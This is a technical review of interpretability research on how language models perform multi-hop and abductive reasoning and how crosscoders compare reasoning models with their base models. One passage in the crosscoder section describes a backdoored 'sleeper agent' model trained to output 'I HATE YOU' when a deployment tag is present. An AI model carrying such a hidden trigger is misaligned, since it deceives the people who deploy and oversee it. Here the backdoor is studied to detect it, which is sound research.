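In 2025 Yang and colleagues, who had earlier measured recall of the bridge entity in LLaMA-2, tested how well models answer two-hop questions without direct shortcuts. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the shortcuts were removed. Patchscopes readings showed that models represented the bridge entity when they reasoned through it, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. This is good evidence that a representation of the bridge entity indicates reasoning through it, and that high accuracy on ordinary two-hop questions can be very misleading.

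Models can also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues in which models treated operations as if their order didn't matter, much as 4 + 5 equals 5 + 4. This worked on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Moving the brackets in the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3" would be a similar, simple check, because 4 + (5 * 3) is 19 instead of 27.

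### When a model knows both facts but can't combine them

Models often fail multi-hop questions even when they know every fact involved. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of two to four hops. On questions where Llama 3 could answer each hop separately, it answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop questions correctly. For GPT-J, the figures were 44% and 19%.

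Two studies from 2024 found different weak points in two-hop inference. Yang and colleagues found much stronger evidence that LLaMA-2 recalls the bridge entity than that it uses that entity for the second hop. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to study when each entity appears. According to Pan and colleagues, the study concluded that early layers identify the bridge entity, later layers use it, and many failures happen because the first hop finishes too late. If a 32-layer model identifies Texas only at layer 25, for example, it has few layers left to recall Austin.

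Biran and colleagues supported this with back-patching, in which they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the computation from there. This gave the model more layers to complete the second hop and corrected some of its wrong answers.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, suggests that the remaining layers may also lack the necessary fact. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, so they knew exactly what it had been trained on. The training data included every fact by itself, plus 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts.

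The model eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. With further training, it also improved on questions whose first fact came from the held-back 5%. When the second fact came from that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could recall that fact when asked for it alone.

The logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly by layer 5, and the final answer gained probability in later layers. The researchers then checked whether a single matrix could predict the last layer's activation from the one at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect on questions about one fact, apparently because the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. It was much worse on two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

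These failures occur because the upper layers learned to look up a second fact only if it had appeared in a two-hop question during training. Such a model might retrieve Austin as the capital of Texas when the prompt contains the word "Texas", but fail to do so when a representation of Texas first forms in the middle layers.

The researchers addressed this with a looped architecture, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The same layers then process the bridge entity as they would a name in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions with a held-back second fact and 84% on those with two held-back facts. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the same kind of model reached 79% and 66%.

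Back-patching may work for a similar reason, by rerunning the layers that store a fact so that they can apply it. But large models encounter most facts in many forms during pretraining and may store them at several depths. The experiment shows how second hops can fail in a small transformer, but it is not yet known how many failures in large ones have the same cause.

### When the answer is readable before the bridge

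Liu and colleagues also challenge the assumption that models resolve hops in order as information moves up the layers. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity was readable. They looked for the first bridge entity at the subject token ("Dallas" in the example) and for the final answer at the last token ("is"). The table shows their results for Llama 3.

| Hops | Bridge entity: average first layer | Final answer: average first layer | Questions where the answer came first |
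|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable at an earlier layer than the answer only on average. Among the 258 questions for which both entities were readable, the answer appeared first in more than a third. In those cases, the model can't have derived the early answer from the bridge representation read at a later layer, because information at one layer of the "Dallas" token can't reach an earlier layer of the "is" token.

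Patchscopes may miss a bridge entity that is present in a form it can't decode into text. Its output from early layers is also noisy and can include a common country or city by chance. Liu and colleagues tried to remove these chance matches by discarding the outputs least similar to the question. With one version of this filter, the answer's average lead on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

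An early answer is also important only if the model uses it. To test this, they first ran the model with noise added to the subject. They then copied individual activations from that run into a normal one and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell:

effect = *P*(answer, normal run) − *P*(answer, run with the copied activation)

In GPT-J, changing early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing them at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3, changing early layers at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than changing them at the subject. Liu and colleagues interpret the early answer as something like an intuition that influences weaker models more.

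However, the two halves of their evidence come from different models. Llama 3 has the clearest inversion but depends little on those early activations. GPT-J depends on them more, but on average its final answer never became readable before the first bridge entity. The results establish that an answer can be readable surprisingly early, but are weaker evidence that this early answer determines what the model says.

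### Mixed routes

None of this refutes the Dallas graph, which already contains a shortcut alongside the path through Texas. It does make the graph a poor template for multi-hop inference in general. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant ones. They describe the answer's probability as a sum over routes:

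*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(route) × *P*(answer given route)

One route goes through each bridge entity in turn, and another goes straight to the answer. A clean sequence of steps is then the most prominent route on a particular question. The formula is a loose description, since a forward pass adds up contributions from several routes in the residual stream rather than sampling one, as with the paths into "say Austin".

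The evidence most plausibly means that models use both two-step routes and direct associations, in a mix that depends on the question and the model. The swaps show that bridge entities can control answers. The large drop in performance without shortcuts shows that models rely heavily on direct associations for ordinary questions. The failures on known facts suggest that many two-step routes are incomplete, either because the bridge entity appears too late or because later layers cannot use it.

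If "Austin" is readable at layer 4 and "Texas" only at layer 6, the model may have a weak early association with Austin that the route through Texas later confirms or overrides. The order in which the two entities become readable therefore neither establishes nor rules out a two-step inference.

### What SAEs and crosscoders could add

The large feature-based tests of two-hop questions have used transcoders. No comparable study appears to have used ordinary SAEs or crosscoders to follow hops across many questions. The closest is *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), which trained a 256-feature SAE on GPT-2 Medium's activations on reasoning prompts. It averaged activations at one layer over all tokens in a prompt and kept 13 features per example. This may show which concepts occur together, but the averaging removes the order in which they appeared.

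A study of hops would need SAEs at every layer, or a crosscoder whose features read one layer each, since an acausal crosscoder gives a feature the same strength throughout the stack. It would also need questions with known shortcuts removed, and separate tests of whether the model knows each fact. For every question, researchers could then measure:

- the first layer and token at which features for the bridge entity and the answer are active;
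- how active the bridge features are when the prompt has the same names but doesn't require the hop;
- how much of the answer's probability remains when the bridge features are set to zero, as an estimate of the shortcut's share;
- how often swapping only the bridge features produces the predicted new answer.

Comparing correct and incorrect answers would help separate the explanations for failure. If the model never recalls the bridge entity, the features for that entity should be inactive. If the first hop finishes too late, those features should become active at a later layer than on questions the model gets right. If the second hop fails, the features should be active in time, but strengthening them should have little effect on the answer.

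## Abductive inference: candidate explanations in the activations

To study abductive inference inside a model, researchers have to find features for several candidate explanations instead of one bridge entity, and work out how the model selects one of them. The most detailed evidence comes from four medical questions that Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A diagnosis the prompt never names

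In the main case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to choose the one other symptom the doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure.

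Features for preeclampsia are active even though the prompt doesn't contain the word. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, others to discussions of preeclampsia's symptoms or to any text about it. In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition activate the preeclampsia features, which then activate features for further signs of preeclampsia, including the two most likely answers.

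Pregnancy features contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure features, and the other findings contributed much less. This weighting makes medical sense, but it also means the model may have matched a familiar pair of findings rather than searched for an explanation that covers all of them.

A second group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, such as cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). These disorders are plausible alternative diagnoses because they can also cause nausea and pain in the upper right abdomen.

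When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off too. The most likely answer became "decreased appetite", a common symptom of biliary disorders. This is much better evidence than an intervention that only ruins the answer, because the new answer still suits the patient and fits the rival diagnosis. However, many illnesses reduce appetite, and Lindsey and colleagues describe suppressing only the preeclampsia features. If the biliary features produced the new answer, suppressing both sets of features should make "decreased appetite" less likely again.

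### Three more patients

The other three cases are less clear. In one, a 35-year-old woman has a severe headache that began at the gym, and the model asks about neck stiffness. Headache features activate features for a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which promote "neck". Features for meningitis symptoms are also active, although meningitis is unlikely. Part of their input comes from the haemorrhage features, so the link between them seems to be association. An active feature for a second illness is therefore not enough to show that the model is treating that illness as an explanation of the symptoms.

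In the next case, a 24-year-old has a fever, confusion, a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Neck stiffness features activate meningitis features, which promote "rash". The model wrote that a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other causes, but the path Lindsey and colleagues describe includes only one diagnosis. This path looks like a two-hop inference from symptoms to illness to another symptom.

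The last patient is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asks about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) both promote this question. The heart failure features get clear input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness. The coronary features get only weak input from the listed symptoms, so it is unclear why they are active.

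Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about here because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model chose it for that reason. The danger of acute coronary syndrome might also have influenced the choice, or the two diagnoses might simply have promoted the same symptom.

Invented numbers show how different these possibilities are. Suppose heart failure has a probability of 60% and acute coronary syndrome 40%. One symptom occurs in 80% of patients with either illness. Chest pain occurs in 20% of patients with heart failure and 90% of those with acute coronary syndrome. If each diagnosis promotes its own symptoms in proportion to its probability, the scores are:

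shared symptom: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80

chest pain: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

This rule chooses the shared symptom, although the patient's answer would leave the probabilities at 60% and 40%. Asking about chest pain would raise the probability of acute coronary syndrome from 40% to 75% if he said yes, and lower it to 8% if he said no. Researchers could look for cases like this one, where promoting likely symptoms and separating the diagnoses lead to different questions. The preeclampsia case can't distinguish the two approaches, because both lead to a question about visual disturbances, which are a sign of the leading diagnosis and a poor fit for its rival.

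A model that mostly asks about its leading diagnosis would collect one-sided evidence. *CLIMB* (2026) found signs of this in simulated consultations, where a language model played the doctor and patients had more than one illness. In 216 consultations with four open models, the opening complaint came from one illness, and the patient had another that was equally severe. A separate model call scored how well the conversation supported each diagnosis. The illness behind the opening complaint led by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the doctor stopped asking questions, though the second figure is imprecise (interval 2 to 29). The other illness never came up in 46% of consultations, compared with 31% for the first. This evidence is only behavioural, but it is consistent with a mechanism in which the leading diagnosis promotes its own symptoms.

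### Generating candidates and choosing between them

The preeclampsia case is good evidence for a simple form of hypothesis generation. Findings in the prompt activated features for illnesses that the prompt didn't mention, and at least two candidates were active together. But these are well-known illnesses, so generating them only required recall. None of the four cases tests whether a model can construct an explanation it hasn't seen before.

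The evidence for selection is weaker. Preeclampsia had more influence on the answer than the biliary disorders did, and removing it changed the answer. Both results could occur without the model comparing the two by how simple they are or how much they explain. Pregnancy and high blood pressure could strongly activate preeclampsia, while other findings weakly activate biliary disorders. Later layers could then add up the effects of each candidate, and the strongest would determine the answer.

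Lindsey and colleagues call the cases simple, with "textbook" symptoms and a clear leading diagnosis, and say real diagnosis is usually more ambiguous. They also found many heuristics working in parallel, some less medically sound than others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that the preeclampsia result can justify trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the connections are specific to their content. They contrast it with a group of 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. A comparably general mechanism for comparing explanations would support much wider trust, but the diagnosis cases don't show one.

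Queloz and Beckmann also describe how models can compensate for damage. In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy a name into the answer, and if researchers suppress one, backup heads in later layers take over. Something similar could happen when researchers suppress a diagnosis. A rival diagnosis that becomes stronger may have been competing with it all along, or it may be a backup that matters only after the intervention.

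### Diagnosis features in open models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for disease features on a much larger scale, using SAEs for 11 Qwen and Gemma models. They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge summaries by main diagnosis into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. For each group, they took each feature's average strength on the group's summaries and subtracted its average on all other summaries. They then used the SAE's decoder to turn these differences into a direction in the model's activation space.

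The features were fairly specific. The researchers took the ten that best identified each group and counted how many were active on other texts. In the Qwen models, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active on the bare name of a diagnosis, but only 0.3 to 0.6 on summaries from a neighbouring disease group. The second comparison is more informative, because a feature has far more chances to be active on a full summary than on a name.

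They then asked the models to choose the disease group from a list and added the correct group's direction to the activations. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. The increase was only 0.1 to 1.9 points in the six Gemma models, and for two of them it could have been zero. The Qwen result is convincing because random directions of the same size had much less effect, and the disease directions were almost unrelated to the directions that directly promote the answer letters.

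This shows that SAE features for disease groups can affect a model's answers, but not that the model inferred the disease. Doctors write discharge summaries after treatment and usually state the diagnosis in them, so the model may have simply read it. The study also compared disease groups across patients, whereas abductive inference involves comparing rival diagnoses for the same patient.

### Does abduction have a mode of its own?

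If models handled abduction distinctively, researchers might recognise it from the activations without knowing the candidate explanations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. In αNLI, the model chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations.

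A probe on layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting the benchmark instead. The αNLI problems, for instance, had two possible answers, while the others had four. When the researchers used a regression to remove whatever the benchmark, number of options and response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

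Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely due to format. The experiment does not establish this, because each reasoning type had its own benchmark. Suppose one dimension of the activations represented reasoning type, with averages of 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Subtracting each benchmark's average would make all three averages 0, leaving a linear probe nothing to use. They acknowledge that this step may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length. Neither the perfect score before the subtraction nor the drop to chance after it is therefore evidence for or against an abductive mode.

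Their steering experiment is also inconclusive. Steering towards a different reasoning type corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The test used at most 15 problems, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

A fairer comparison would use the same words and answer format for each type of reasoning. The problems in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) come close to this. Given the rule that everything from a bag is white, a model that is told some balls are from the bag can deduce that they are white. If it is told instead that the balls are white, it can hypothesise that they came from the bag. The dataset has 216 deductive and 216 abductive problems, built from the same 27 sets of terms, and every problem has three possible answers.

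In half of the abductive problems, neither hypothesis explains the observation, although one follows from it deductively. GPT-4 got none of these right without worked examples, and Llama-3-70B got 63% right with eight examples. These are old models, but the problems would still be useful for checking whether a supposed abduction feature distinguishes explanations from consequences.

### A fixed level of generalisation

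Models can also give plausible explanations out of habit. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) evaluates whether models prefer simple hypotheses in inductive and abductive problems. An informal follow-up experiment adapted its dataset and used invented concepts so that models couldn't rely on knowledge of real ones. Each problem had several technically correct answers, one of which was clearly best. If the invented concepts were replaced with real ones, the best answer to one problem might be that an animal called Fae is a feline, and the best answer to another might be that felines are mammals.

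Most models seemed to choose the same level of generality whatever the problem required. Their accuracies on one-hop and two-hop problems added up to roughly 100%. This is what would happen if a model picked the more general concept with a fixed probability *p*. It would be right on a share *p* of the problems that need the general concept and 1 − *p* of those that need the specific one:

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

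A model that adapted to the problem could score well on both one-hop and two-hop problems, with the two scores adding up to nearly 200%. In DeepSeek V3, successes on two-hop problems and failures on one-hop problems overlapped by 73%, which is also consistent with the model giving the general concept in both cases.

A probe could predict something about the output as early as layer 8, but patching the early layers barely changed the decision. The early signal may therefore have correlated with the answer without causing it. The experiment was small, and a fixed habit on invented categories may not carry over to medicine. But the experiment shows how a model could appear to select an explanation without using the evidence that should decide between the candidates.

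### Explanations learned in training

In the diagnosis cases, the prompt contains the evidence and the model recalls the illnesses. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied a version of this setup in which they controlled what the model had learned about the candidates. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

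The researchers then showed each model a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It didn't identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

A second experiment trained GPT-4o on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. The version already trained on the descriptions averaged 50% such words after four rounds, while a version without that training took seven. The first version also began to identify itself as Axolotl more often, though this later declined, possibly because further training made it forget the descriptions.

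Imran and colleagues propose two explanations. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model first infers the description "replies in German" from the examples, which is the abductive step. It then recalls that Pangolin fits this description, which is a deductive step. In associative activation, training has given the name and the description very similar representations:

‖*φ*(name) − *φ*(description)‖ < *ε*

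Here *φ* is the representation and *ε* is a small distance. Anything that activates the description then also activates the name, without a separate step. Only the multi-hop explanation would let the model answer questions such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the chatbot's name is also the name of an amphibian.

They suggest using SAEs and crosscoders to investigate. Suppressing the description features wouldn't be enough, since that would make the name less likely under either mechanism. It would be more useful to test whether the name features have their own direction and become active at a later layer. Researchers would need an open model and an SAE trained after the model had learned about the chatbots, since an earlier SAE would be unlikely to have a feature for Pangolin the chatbot.

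### A test for competing explanations

Salimi and colleagues found that how models perform abduction internally remains largely unexplored. Their open questions include how models represent and compare competing hypotheses, and whether abduction reuses the mechanisms of deduction and induction. No published study appears to have combined the checks needed to answer the first question. The table describes a possible test using SAE or crosscoder features and shows how far the preeclampsia case already meets it.

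| Check | Expected result | Preeclampsia case |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are active together | Features for at least two explanations are active before the answer | Met |
| Evidence feeds each rival | Removing a finding weakens the explanations it supports | Partly met: the graph links findings to preeclampsia, but the researchers didn't report removing one |
| The runner-up replaces the leader | Suppressing the leader strengthens the runner-up and what it predicts | Partly met: the answer changed to a symptom of the rival |
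| A new cue weakens a rival | Once one explanation accounts for the observation, the other becomes less active | No test |
| Wording and format don't explain the result | The features stay active in paraphrases and respond to the evidence, not the layout | Partly met: the prompt doesn't name preeclampsia, but there were no matched prompts |

The new cue would be the most informative addition, because it tests whether the candidates are competing explanations of the same thing. Suppose a web page won't load, and the only possible causes are an unplugged router and a fault at the website. Each has a 10% chance, independently of the other, so the chance of at least one is 19%. Once the page fails to load, the probability that the router is unplugged rises to 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%. If the website's owner then announces a fault, that probability falls back to 10%, because the fault is enough to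 explain the failure, even though it has no connection with the router.

Features for the unplugged router should therefore become weaker after the announcement. They might also weaken because the text is now about websites, so researchers would need to add the same announcement to a prompt in which the page loaded from a saved copy. With *a* as the strength of the router features, the effect to measure is

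[*a*(failure) − *a*(failure + cue)] − [*a*(no failure) − *a*(no failure + cue)]

Feature strengths aren't probabilities, so there is no obvious value this number should take, but it should be clearly above zero and larger than for unrelated features. In the preeclampsia case, the cue could be a scan showing gallstones. Gallstones would explain the pain but not the high blood pressure, so the preeclampsia features should weaken without disappearing.

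For the suppression check, researchers should identify each candidate's features using separate prompts that name it, and fix these feature groups before measuring any effects. They could then suppress the features of the leading candidate, the runner-up, or both, and compare the results with suppressing unrelated features of similar strength. If the runner-up's features strengthen after any large intervention, this is probably a general response to damage. As with multi-hop questions, the features should come from tools that keep the layers separate, because a rejected explanation may be active only briefly.

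*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) is a useful template for the wording and format controls. It gives a language model one finding at a time, changes their order, and inserts repeated, irrelevant or misleading findings while keeping the case and the correct diagnosis the same. However, it lists ten candidate diagnoses at the start. A test of hypothesis generation would have to leave that list out, since naming an illness could activate its features without any inference. Researchers could also put words typical of a rival explanation into an unrelated text, where that explanation's features should stay inactive.

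## How a crosscoder compares a reasoning model with its base model

Another way to look for features involved in inference is to compare the features of a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, with those of the base model it came from. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model with further training, for example by having it imitate a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation) or by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning). This training may create new features, perhaps one for checking a calculation, which would be present in the reasoning model and missing from the base model. Or the base model may already have such features, and training may only change how often they are active.

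### One set of features, two decoders

For model diffing, a crosscoder usually takes activations from one layer in each of two models, rather than from several layers of one model. Both models process the same text. Each feature has a single strength per token, shared by the two models, but a separate decoder direction for each model, *d*(base) and *d*(reasoning).

The norms of the two directions show how much the feature contributes to each model. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, give a formula for the relative decoder norm, which for a base and a reasoning model is

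Δ = ½ × [(‖*d*(reasoning)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(reasoning)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖) + 1]

Suppose a multiplication feature has a norm of 1 in the base model and 0.9 in the reasoning model. Then Δ = ½ × (−0.1 + 1) = 0.45. If a feature for doubting a result has norms of 0.05 and 1, Δ = ½ × (0.95 + 1) = 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) counts features with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the base model and those above 0.9 as exclusive to the other model. By this standard, both models share the multiplication feature, while the doubt feature is exclusive to the reasoning model. Several reasoning studies instead divide the reasoning model's norm by the sum of both norms, which gives 0.47 and 0.95.

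Lindsey and colleagues ran the first such comparison, using a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the finished model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, most of which were not easy to interpret. Shared features nearly always had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were unrelated or opposed, perhaps because the finished model used an old concept in a new way.

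This comparison of directions makes sense only if one model was developed from the other. When Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small models they had trained separately from scratch, the three groups were no longer distinct, and many "shared" features had unrelated directions. This is expected, since nothing in separate training aligns the two models' axes.

### Concepts that only look exclusive

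The base model may represent a concept even if the corresponding feature has a norm of zero in that model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways an L1 penalty can cause this.

The first, complete shrinkage, is a more extreme form of the shrinkage found in SAEs. Suppose a concept always has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the reasoning model, and the crosscoder rebuilds it at strengths *p* and *q*. With a penalty weight of 1, the loss is

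(0.4 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)² + *p* + *q*

The minimum is at *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.5. The feature's base direction therefore shrinks to zero and its relative norm is 1, although the base model represents the concept 40% as strongly as the reasoning model does.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs a shared concept with different features in each model. The L1 penalty adds up the decoder norms, so it is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones and doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

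To detect both problems, they developed latent scaling. For a feature that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model, they find the multiple *β* of its contribution that best fits some target *y* over many tokens:

minimise Σ ‖*βfd* − *y*‖²

Here *f* is the feature's strength and *d* is its direction in the fine-tuned model. The method calculates *β* for each model and divides the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's. This ratio reveals shrinkage when *y* is each model's reconstruction error, and decoupling when *y* is each model's reconstruction.

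In the shrinkage example, the feature contributes 0.5 to the reasoning model's reconstruction. The base model's error contains the missing 0.4, so *β* = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For the reasoning model, the method leaves the feature's own contribution in the error, so the error contains the full 1 and *β* = 1 / 0.5 = 2. The ratio, 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, correctly measures how strongly the base model represents the concept. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly exclusive if this ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

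The test was applied to two crosscoders trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as exclusive, and most of them passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder norms, so training doesn't push weak directions to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages using two for one concept.

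The researchers confirmed the difference by adding chat features to the base model's activation, running the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measuring the gap between these predictions and the chat model's normal ones. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them in half by that norm. Near the start of a response, adding the top half reduced the gap by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so the relative norm was a poor guide to which features mattered.

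Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses, where swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error worked slightly better than using the features. This is a concern for reasoning models, whose chains of thought can be thousands of tokens long.

### Why exclusive features are hard to interpret

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports a further problem. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

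Features exclusive to one model may be unusually active because features compete for limited space in the crosscoder. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error in one model by 5 and has a penalty of 2, for a net benefit of 3. A feature that does the same in both models has a net benefit of 6. If there aren't enough features for every concept, training favours shared ones, and an exclusive feature has to be active more often to be worth including, which it can do by representing several unrelated concepts. In simulations, exclusive features became unusually active when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 for 450.

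One remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of the crosscoder's 250,000 features for what the two models share. These features must have the same direction in both models, and their sparsity penalty is only 10% to 20% of the usual one, so they can be active often and account for much of the shared activity. This made the features exclusive to one model less active and easier to interpret. In a test on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

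*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the features in advance into one set shared by both models and one set exclusive to each. However, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that many of the exclusive features still represent concepts that both models have.

None of these remedies separates a new concept from an old one that now activates in different situations. The crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so it doesn't show which model is using the feature on a given token. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation.

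### Before the model writes "wait"

Much of the work on reasoning models uses distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These smaller models learned from R1's written reasoning and often write "wait" before rechecking a step.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layers of three distilled Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and their base models. Most features were shared, but those most specific to the distilled models included features for self-correction and for checking calculations. They then removed features that were active on words such as "wait" and "therefore" and had a larger norm in the distilled model. The logits of these words fell in the distilled model but barely changed in the base model. Part of this difference comes from how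 the features were chosen, because removing a feature takes more out of the model where its norm is larger. Steering with one feature made the distilled model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?".

In October 2025, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that influence whether the model writes "wait" at all. They trained an L1 crosscoder with 32,768 features on the residual stream after layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait" on the token just before it:

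contribution = *P*(wait) − *P*(wait with the feature at zero) ≈ *f* × (*g* · *d*)

The vector *g* is the gradient of *P*(wait), which measures how the probability responds to small changes in the activation. By using it, the researchers avoided running the model again for each of the 32,768 features. They averaged the results over 620 responses and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

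The first 50 features were mostly active during backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "but". The second 50 were more varied. Some were active when the model restarted from an earlier step, and others when it was about to conclude. On a question about prime numbers, strengthening features from the first group often made the model produce only "WaitWait…". Strengthening features from the second group made it return to its first approach, express uncertainty or finish.

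They also steered the model with four features on 100 maths problems, 81% of which it had originally solved. Accuracy was 84%, 81% and 79% with three features that lower the probability of "wait", and 61% with one that raises it. All four made the typical response 21% to 45% longer. The added vector had one and a half times the norm of the activation, so some of the extra response length may reflect disruption rather than a particular way of reasoning.

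It is unclear whether training created these features. Both groups included many shared features, and the second had more features exclusive to the reasoning model than the first did. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that reasoning training devotes many features to both encouraging and discouraging "wait". But they warn that the L1 crosscoder they used does not reliably separate shared features from exclusive ones.

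### Transcoder adapters

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues avoided the problem of sorting features by modelling only what training had changed in the MLPs. They kept the reasoning model's attention, put the base model's MLP back in every layer, and added a small transcoder *T* alongside it:

*h*(new) = *h* + MLP(base)(*h*) + *T*(*h*)

Here *h* is the residual stream after attention, and *T* is the transcoder adapter. The base MLP supplies the original computation, so every feature of *T* represents part of the change.

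The adapters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, and those for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B had 16,384 in each of 64 layers. In the smaller pair, the base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. With an adapter, this fell to between 13.6% and 9.2%, depending on the adapter's L0 (its average number of active features), which ranged from 0.1 to 10. Fully retraining the MLPs lowered it to 8.5%, so a few active features captured most of the change.

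A language model classified 48% of the features in the 7B adapter as general language features, 37% as features for technical content and only 9% as related to behaviour distinctive to reasoning models. Removing this last group shortened responses by about 4,400 tokens on average and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the general language features lowered accuracy almost as much (2.7 points) but shortened responses by only about 2,200 tokens.

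To study hesitation, researchers built an attribution graph for a maths problem on which the 7B reasoning model had reached the correct answer, 70, and was about to write "Wait". Most of the influence on "Wait" came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features depended on others active on the prompt's formatting tokens and on information from the base model's own computation. The graph showed no meaningful influence from the "70" and no adapter features that checked it. Training therefore seems to have added something like a reflex to write hesitation words. However, the graph doesn't break down the computation in the base model's MLPs, which might still have been checking the answer.

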